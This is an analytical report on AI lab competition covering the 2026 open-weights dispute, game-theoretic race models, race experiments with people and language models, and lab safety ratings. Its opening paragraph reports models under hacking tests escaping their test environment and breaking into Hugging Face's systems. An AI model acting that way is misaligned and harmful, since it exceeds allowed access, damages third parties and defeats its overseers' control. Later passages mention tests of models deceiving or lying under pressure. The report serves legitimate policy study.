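Both supporters and critics of open weights can cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with some of their refusals reduced when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed weights had not prevented the attack, and OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed, and Zuckerberg later wrote that they relied on open models to fix the flaws. The case supports giving defenders better tools, but vetted access to closed models could do that too. It also shows how much damage a capable model can do without its safeguards, which anyone can remove from an open model.

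### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July and came close to the best American models on some tests. According to the trade site PPC Land, Axios reported on 20 July that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. Officials had discussed cutting Chinese labs off from American business and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who were worried about innovation had stopped each plan. One unnamed source said leading AI labs or their allies had proposed a ban every three to five months.

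On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against such restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Reflection. They argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models, increase competition and give customers control of their own data. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

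Google and OpenAI first stayed out but signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic was not among them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

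Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. In the post, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, Amodei argued, but would not stop criminals or the Chinese military. Amodei asked the government for three other things:

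- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
- Act against distillation on an industrial scale, which Amodei said could bring Chinese labs within months of the American frontier.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Nearly everyone involved had money at stake. The later list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes several kinds of company with different reasons to sign.

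| Group | Commercial interest | Argument on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel) | More companies running models means more buyers for chips | Competition lowers costs and spreads the benefits |
| Clouds and hosts (Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI) | They can sell models they did not train | Customers avoid depending on one supplier |
| Software companies (Box, Replit, ServiceNow) | Cheaper models for their products | Most jobs do not need a frontier model |
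| Security companies (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks) | Models they can adapt for security work | Defenders need the same capabilities as attackers |
| Investors (Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator) | Their startups spend less on AI | New firms can compete without training a model |
| Open-weight labs (Meta, Mistral, Reflection) | Freedom to release their own models | Outsiders can find and fix flaws |
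| Leaders that signed late (Google, OpenAI) | Both have open models, and Google's cloud can host others' | Open and closed models can both be useful |
| Anthropic, which did not sign | Sells closed models that open ones undercut | Nobody can withdraw weights or monitor their use |

The signatories' case on competition is strong, and Amodei accepted much of it. Their case on safety is weaker because it relies on a comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can fix it and users can install the new version, but a better version of a model doesn't stop an attacker who keeps the old one. Amodei's example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence such as a vaccine takes years. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, Zuckerberg replied that such attacks have been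 possible for decades but remain rare, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. The past record only partly answers Amodei's concern, which is that models could make these attacks easier.

Amodei's opposition to a ban went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, but all three requests could help the company. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals, and limits on distillation protect the product it sells. Mishcon de Reya notes that a rich lab can pay for compulsory tests more easily than a small one. Amodei did, however, support exempting less capable models.

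The two sides disagreed less about distillation than they seemed to. The signatories defended it as a normal way to improve models but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying, which Amodei said was what Anthropic wanted. The two sides had yet to agree on which copying is unlawful. Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which would protect much of what Anthropic objects to. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the best legal argument against distillation, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The firm also found the complaint awkward coming from an industry that had faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books.

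Enforcement is difficult for Anthropic alone because it often identifies the accounts only after they have collected a great deal of data. A government could penalise the companies behind these accounts. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were possible if an investigation found that Chinese labs had stolen intellectual property.

Amodei's request for equal testing was less successful. In August, according to FutureSearch, the White House exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release. The exemption gave Meta and Reflection another reason to publish their weights.

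## What race models predict about safety at leaders and followers

A lab that spends longer making a system safe gives its rivals time to overtake it. Economists and political scientists study this trade-off with race models, which are simplified mathematical games between competing developers. In several of them, a close rival makes the leader less careful. The models differ more in what they predict for the follower, which may cut corners, wait until its technology improves, or give up.

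### How a close follower makes the leader less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

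A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that enmity between companies might be low if being first brought little advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy.

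Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It has two options:

- It can undercut the leader by just enough to win. Its system then works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's system works with probability s, so the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

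The follower gains by undercutting the leader if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster to 20%. The follower loses in both cases, but the leader becomes less safe as the follower gets closer.

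The follower is also less careful than the leader. With a lead of 0.2, the follower must be willing to build its system at a safety level of 0.2, half the leader's, because otherwise the leader could be safer and still win. The follower's lower safety does no direct harm in the model, since only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know their own. The table shows the results of their formulas when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

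| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know their own capability, because a weak team then has no special reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams choose lower safety levels. With two teams, each team's safety level is its capability divided by 1.5, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6 and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2.

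Adding teams increases the risk in all three rows, but it can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states that learn how capable their rivals are. States compete less when they find they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they find they are close. Races in this model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

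In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once and the race has a single winner. Later models reflect that AI labs can change their plans when a rival slows down or speeds up, and that they earn money during the race.

### When the leader stops and waits

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger until the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

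The hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it never falls as that gap grows. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when their capabilities grow by the same amount.

The firms can settle into either of two patterns. In the racing pattern, both always develop at full speed. The pacing pattern has different rules for a firm that is ahead, a firm that is behind and firms that are level:

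1. A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up.
2. The firm that is ahead may race for a while, then stops and waits for its rival or safety research to catch up. If it is exactly level with safety research, it continues at speed g.
3. Once the firms are level with each other, they pause if they are somewhat ahead of safety research, and then both advance at speed g.

The follower has no reason to slow down, because its weaker technology doesn't add to the danger. Its catching up also makes waiting more attractive to the leader. So until the firms are level, only the leader holds back. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it never stops racing.

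Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms gain more from faster growth than they lose from the danger |
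| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never does |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing adds ½ to each firm's speed, and each unit of shared progress raises profits at a rate of α − β = 1, so racing makes profits grow faster by 0.5. The upper cutoff is for a firm that slows down alone. Its rival's progress continues, so it loses profit growth at the full rate of α = 2, twice the loss when both firms slow down.

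A hazard rate of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster in one unit of time, and a rate of 1.0 means about 63%. In that time, a racing firm could multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stood still. The firms accept these odds because a disaster costs them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to everyone else.

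In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, two level firms each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.34 from racing forever, measured against their initial profit. But if a leader with a small lead slows down and its rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing. That 1.5% loss is enough to make it race. The problem is therefore one of trust, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race whatever the other did. The post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects that comparison.

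### Why hidden models make restraint harder

A leader that sees at once that a rival has started racing can respond before the rival gains much. But a firm that keeps its newest model secret can race for a while without provoking a response. If rivals discover the model after a lag of L, the firm has by then built a lead of (1 − g)L, which continues to raise its profits after they respond.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.61 units of time if the hazard rate is a constant 0.9 and the other values are the same as before. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09 units, because firms have less to fear from a race. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard rate is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the rate is above the upper cutoff.

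Such lags exist in practice. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and knows that the other is rational, both stop before the danger passes a certain level. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they may race until a disaster happens.

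The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm thinks its rival might be a reckless type that never stops. If each thinks this likely enough, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would gain by changing alone). At intermediate levels of trust, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for that proof than stop first. Better information about rivals therefore helps most when firms already have some trust in one another.

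### More firms and more resources

Both of those models have only two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets the number vary. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

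There is also a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions a "suicide region".

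Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. Cutting every lab's access to chips could therefore make a small group of labs less safe, even though it would slow them down.

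The effect of a new challenger depends on where its resources come from. A startup that hires the leaders' researchers and rents chips they would otherwise use divides a fixed pool of resources. A lab with new money from a government or a parent company also makes the pool larger, so the result for a fixed pool does not show whether such a lab makes the race more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious new entrant could lead private rivals to be more careful. The entrant could be a publicly funded lab that puts safety first or a private firm that credibly commits to moving slowly. This differs from the racing pattern in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the rival continues at full speed when a firm slows down.

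*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. An agreement between rivals would reduce the pressure from the contest but would not make a firm more patient.

### When a follower deploys a risky technology

A follower's own technology can also cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a powerful technology. Their knowledge grows by chance over time, through three levels. At the highest level, the technology is perfectly safe. Below that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

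The follower starts one level behind the leader. It can deploy at once, using a technology it barely understands, or wait until it catches up and get the same performance more safely. It deploys at once only when losing would be very damaging and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning.

When enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the danger is greatest while the follower is behind and falls when it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is weak, the follower holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. A desperate follower can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

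Safety research can also make a race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and both states may choose whether to deploy their most powerful versions. If each deployment has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can still hold back. Below 17%, both always deploy their most powerful version. Reducing the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore lead a follower that had been holding back to deploy. Large enough reductions in risk make the race safer again.

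These results apply most directly to governments. Enmity between labs is probably lower, because a company would rarely consider a rival's success almost as bad as a disaster. But enmity may vary among challengers. A startup that would close if it came second has more reason to gamble than Meta's lab, whose parent company has other income.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might be able to persuade a follower to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. In return, the follower stops its own research towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that would bring a decisive advantage. If either side breaks the agreement,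 both start racing again.

Cash payments would work less well because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the follower would know this from the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

Whether the bargain works depends on how far behind the follower is. In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. The bargain then works only if the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind would rather try to win. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from it and prefers not to share.

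In other cases, any large enough gap prevents a race. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far behind stops its research even without a deal.

AI companies already share some older technology by releasing the weights of weaker models, but they don't ask anyone to stop research in return. Shared knowledge also spreads more easily among companies than in the race model, because other labs could use it without joining the agreement.

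### Followers who give up or gamble

Fudenberg and Koh trace the idea of the discouraged follower to economists' patent-race models from the 1980s, in which firms can see their rivals' progress. A follower that is too far behind may stop because its chance of winning no longer justifies the cost.

Suppose a prize is worth $10 billion and staying in the race costs $1 billion. A lab with a 20% chance of winning expects to gain $1 billion after costs. A lab with a 5% chance expects to lose $500 million and should leave. Its departure would give the leader more time for safety work.

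This discouragement effect is probably weaker in AI than in a patent race, where second place may earn nothing. Challengers can sell cheap or specialised models without being first. But some companies, such as Databricks, have given up training large models.

A follower that stays in the race may gamble on a risky project. For example, a challenger 10 points behind on a capability test might have to choose between a research method that reliably adds 5 points and one that has a 20% chance of adding 15 and otherwise adds nothing. The risky method adds only 3 points on average, but only it could put the challenger ahead. A lab with a comfortable lead would choose the reliable method.

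Experiments with contests support this reasoning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the prize. But a technical gamble need not be dangerous, because a challenger could try an unusual model design and still test it thoroughly before releasing it.

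### Leaders who fear replacing their own product

A leader gains less than a newcomer from releasing a better model, because the new model replaces revenue the leader already earns. If a leader earns $10 billion a year from its current model and a better one would bring in $12 billion, releasing it adds only $2 billion, while a newcomer that could win the same market would gain the full $12 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect, an idea that goes back to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962. It gives a leader a reason to take its time, and the leader could use some of that time for safety.

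A close challenger can remove that reason. If a rival's launch would cut the leader's revenue to $4 billion, releasing the better model first would be worth $8 billion to the leader. AI companies do replace their own products, as Anthropic has with its Sonnet models. With three labs so close at the front, a leader probably fears losing customers to a rival more than it wants to protect an old model.

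### Race games with people

Fernández Domingos and Han tested these ideas on people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round (2.4 or 2, depending on the rival's choice, against 1 or 0.6 for Safe). The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

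The player who had gone further won 100 points but could then lose everything, a risk the player who finished behind did not face. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. In the 60% version, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The experiment did not confirm the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

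The strongest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless was weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

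The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. They could lose their points to a setback only if they caught up, so Unsafe play carried no penalty while they stayed behind. A real challenger, however, can suffer from an accident or a scandal whatever its position.

### Race games with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models used a narrow range of strategies, while individual people varied widely.

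The researchers also ran games with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. Some players' instructions described their company's executive as more or less willing to take risks.

| Model and instruction | Unsafe choices when leading or tied for the lead | Unsafe choices when alone in last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no instruction about risk | 19.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, most willing to take risks | 63.2% | 50.2% |
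| GPT-5.4-nano, no instruction about risk | 83.6% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but when its instructions favoured risk, it took more when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this may be because the game's rules let players advance faster by making unsafe choices, so the most reckless players tend to end up in the lead. The same problem affects comparisons of real labs, since a lab may be ahead because it took risks earlier.

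Choices in these games may also not reflect strategy, because a language model can recall the rules without being able to follow the game. The researchers tested this only on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The experiments show how much the choice of model and the wording of instructions can affect the results, but they provide little evidence about how companies behave.

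### Where the predictions agree and conflict

The most consistent result across the models is that developers have less reason to neglect safety when losing to a rival would hurt them less. In most of the models that vary the number of competitors, adding more also increases the risk. The table lists the main conflicts between the models.

| Question | Conflicting predictions | Assumption behind the conflict |
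|---|---|---|
| Does a close follower increase the danger? | Yes for Armstrong and colleagues. For Stafford and colleagues, a capable follower can be more dangerous when it is further behind. | Whether the follower's own technology can cause a disaster |
| Who is more careful? | The leader for Armstrong and colleagues, and also in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. For Stafford and colleagues, the follower may hold back while the leader deploys. | Whether a developer can wait for safer technology, and whose technology creates the danger |
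| Does a follower push harder or give up? | It races at full speed in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. It may quit in patent races and in Stafford and Trager's model. | Whether research costs the follower anything |
| Does information about rivals help? | Ignorance is safest for Armstrong and colleagues. Faster disclosure helps sustain pacing for Fudenberg and Koh. | Whether developers choose once or can respond to each other |
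| Do extra resources make firms safer? | Yes with few firms and no with many, for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. | Whether firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI |

The assumption that only the most capable system is dangerous is reasonable when the risk is losing control of a system more powerful than any before it. It fits cyberattacks poorly, because criminals can use a challenger's open-weight model that is months behind the frontier. For risks of that kind, a follower that races at full speed adds to the danger even if the leader has paused.

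## What labs stand to lose from harm, and how they act on safety

A lab may lose much less than the harm it does, although race models usually assume that a developer loses everything in a disaster it causes. Courts can take only what a company owns, a scandal costs it future profits only if it expects to earn some, and customers care more about some kinds of harm than others. Liability and reputation generally give leaders more reason than challengers to be careful, and the leaders do get the best safety ratings. But challengers in similar positions behave very differently from one another, so competitive position explains only part of how labs act on safety.

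### Liability stops at what a firm owns

Suppose a model causes $10 billion of harm and a court orders its developer to pay for all of it. A firm worth $500 billion can pay, but a firm worth $1 billion would lose everything it has and close, leaving the victims or the public to bear the other $9 billion. Lawyers and economists call the smaller firm judgment-proof.

This affects what each firm will spend on prevention. A safeguard that costs $50 million and reduces the chance of the harm from 2% to 1% would save society an expected $100 million. The larger firm would save the same amount in expected damages, so it would buy the safeguard. The smaller firm would save only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so it would not.

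A big enough disaster would leave any lab unable to pay the damages. Harm of $5 trillion would be more than twice Anthropic's value on the day it listed, and its shares would probably collapse long before a court reached a verdict. A large lab may also expect the government to rescue it, which further weakens its incentive to prevent such a disaster.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance could restore some of the lost incentive. If the law required the $1 billion firm to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, and the saving would cover the safeguard's cost. But a premium that large might put the firm out of business. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects suitable insurance to appear only if governments require it, and proposes a specialised insurer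 for a few major developers. That insurer would not cover the smallest labs, which are the most likely to be judgment-proof.

Victims can sometimes sue a richer company connected to the lab. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself in 2024, his mother sued the startup Character.AI, whose chatbot he had used, and Google. She argued that Google had helped create the chatbot by contributing money, staff and technology. The parties settled in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies.

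Payments so far have been small for companies of this size. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, less than 3% of what it invested in Scale AI, for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children.

### Reputation and future profits

A scandal that cuts expected profits by 5% costs a firm worth $2 trillion about $100 billion, and a firm worth $1 billion about $50 million. Much of the cost of safety work is fixed. For example, a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs about the same to develop whatever the size of the lab. The leader therefore gets more protection for the same spending. A startup that may run out of money next year has even less reason to spend on protecting its profits in 2030.

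Challengers can also wait for someone else to do safety research. Trout points out that this research spills over to rivals, so the lab that pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

An accident can also damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout compares this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. If a challenger's model caused a similar accident, the public might turn against every AI company, and the leaders would lose the most money. The challenger has little reason to consider their losses.

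The records of SpaceXAI and Meta's lab don't consistently show more caution than those of independent startups, even though a scandal could also hurt their parent companies' other businesses.

### Which kinds of safety customers pay for

Business customers want models that don't embarrass them, so a developer can benefit from safety even without a lawsuit or scandal. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and each mistake loses the agency money or goodwill.

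The provider and the agencies can both pay for more safety training. An agency's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how much accidents cost, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost. Each extra batch of data lowers the cost by less than the one before.

In this model, competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Suppose two agencies with fairly similar products each earn $40 million. Under Tsoy's profit formula, if one cuts its costs by a fifth through safety training, its profit rises by about $24 million, partly because it takes customers from the other, whose profit falls by about $5 million. Their combined profit rises by only $19 million. An agency would therefore spend $22 million on the training, even though this leaves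 the two worse off in total.

The provider may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits all the agencies but earns it money only through the fees it negotiates with them. Suppose better training would cost $40 million and add $60 million to the agencies' profits. If the provider could collect half of that gain in fees, it would receive $30 million, so it would not pay for the training.

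A challenger that has to offer low prices probably captures less of the benefit of making its models safer than a leader does. Developers of open-weight models capture the least. DeepSeek, for example, would earn little from safety improvements, because most of what customers spend on its models goes to other companies that host them.

A newcomer could still stand out by being reliable. A bank or hospital might choose a less capable model if it made fewer mistakes or was harder for attackers to manipulate. But Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. A travel agency will pay to prevent bad advice to its own customers, but it gains nothing extra if the AI model also refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Drawing on the literature on accidents, Trout similarly concludes that market pressure works best at preventing harm to a product's buyers and worst at preventing catastrophes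 that hit other people.

### How outsiders rate the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

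The index also reports results from four sets of tests that other researchers designed, and the table below includes two of them. The Center for AI Safety's six tests measure behavior such as whether a model lies under pressure, refuses dangerous virology questions and resists hijacking when it works as an agent. TrustLLM scores truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The index's experts could consider both sets of results, so the three ratings are not fully independent.

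| Lab | Overall grade and score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Center for AI Safety average, May 2026 (lower is better) | TrustLLM, May 2026 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | 34.8 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | 42.3 | 0.58 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | 57.7 | 0.57 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | – | – |
| Z.AI | D- (0.88) | F | D- | 54.5 | 0.58 |
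| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- | 56.3 | 0.60 |
| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | 47.1 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | 60.2 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | 69.3 | 0.50 |

The three leaders on capability also have the three best overall scores. The Center for AI Safety's tests, which leave out Meta, rank the other labs in the same order, except that Google and SpaceXAI swap places. On the virology test, where a lower score means more refusals, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, Grok 4.3 scored 43.9 and Claude scored 42.3. Grok did much worse than Gemini at resisting hijacking, scoring 90.1 against 68.0, where lower is better. On TrustLLM, every lab except Mistral scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

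The leaders are therefore more clearly ahead in their procedures than in their models' behaviour. This may be partly because procedures are easier to judge when a company describes them. A lab that takes precautions but says little about them can look the same as one that takes none. SpaceXAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they ranked in the bottom four.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities, such as whether a lab answered its survey or endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit where labs lose points because people can remove the safeguards from open models. But a company that releases open weights can still publish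 a safety framework, and Meta's framework covers open releases.

The Future of Life Institute hopes the index will create reputational pressure to counter competitive pressure. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, but SpaceXAI fell from fourth to seventh and stopped answering the survey, so reputational pressure does not work on every lab.

### Safety frameworks and tests before release

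By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had published safety frameworks, but Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba had not. Mistral had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories promise to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those limits. Because Mistral hasn't published a framework, outsiders can't check whether it has set any limits. The three Chinese labs had signed a separate set of Chinese commitments.

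A safety framework can be strict on paper and still have little effect. SpaceXAI's, from August 2025, covers events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SpaceXAI also sets numerical limits for some risks that the leaders mostly describe in words. But crossing one of these limits does not trigger any particular safeguard, and the framework does not assign anyone to decide how to respond.

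Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Google's framework sets a standard of security against theft for each capability level. The latest version of Meta's framework, from April 2026, describes possible disasters in detail and covers loss of control, but it does not disclose its limits for chemical and biological risks.

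The leaders' frameworks also have serious gaps. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google could stop a release against the wishes of top executives. ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

The gap between leaders and most challengers is wider in testing. The index's reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks, and they praised Anthropic's tests of whether models deceive or can do AI research. Meta had increased both its own testing and its use of outside testers. SpaceXAI published nothing about its models' ability to do AI research, and the reviewers found little to assess at Mistral or DeepSeek. No company ran trials to measure how much its current flagship model would help people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside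 testers finished some tests only after its staff had been using the model widely, so those tests could not prevent harm during that period.

The index leaves out Moonshot, but the company removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and published test results showing the effect. This precaution is more concrete than any the index lists for Mistral or DeepSeek.

### Known incidents

The leaders' better procedures have not prevented serious failures. The table lists some of the main incidents from the Future of Life Institute's records and later reports. Several are allegations that the companies dispute.

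| Lab | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
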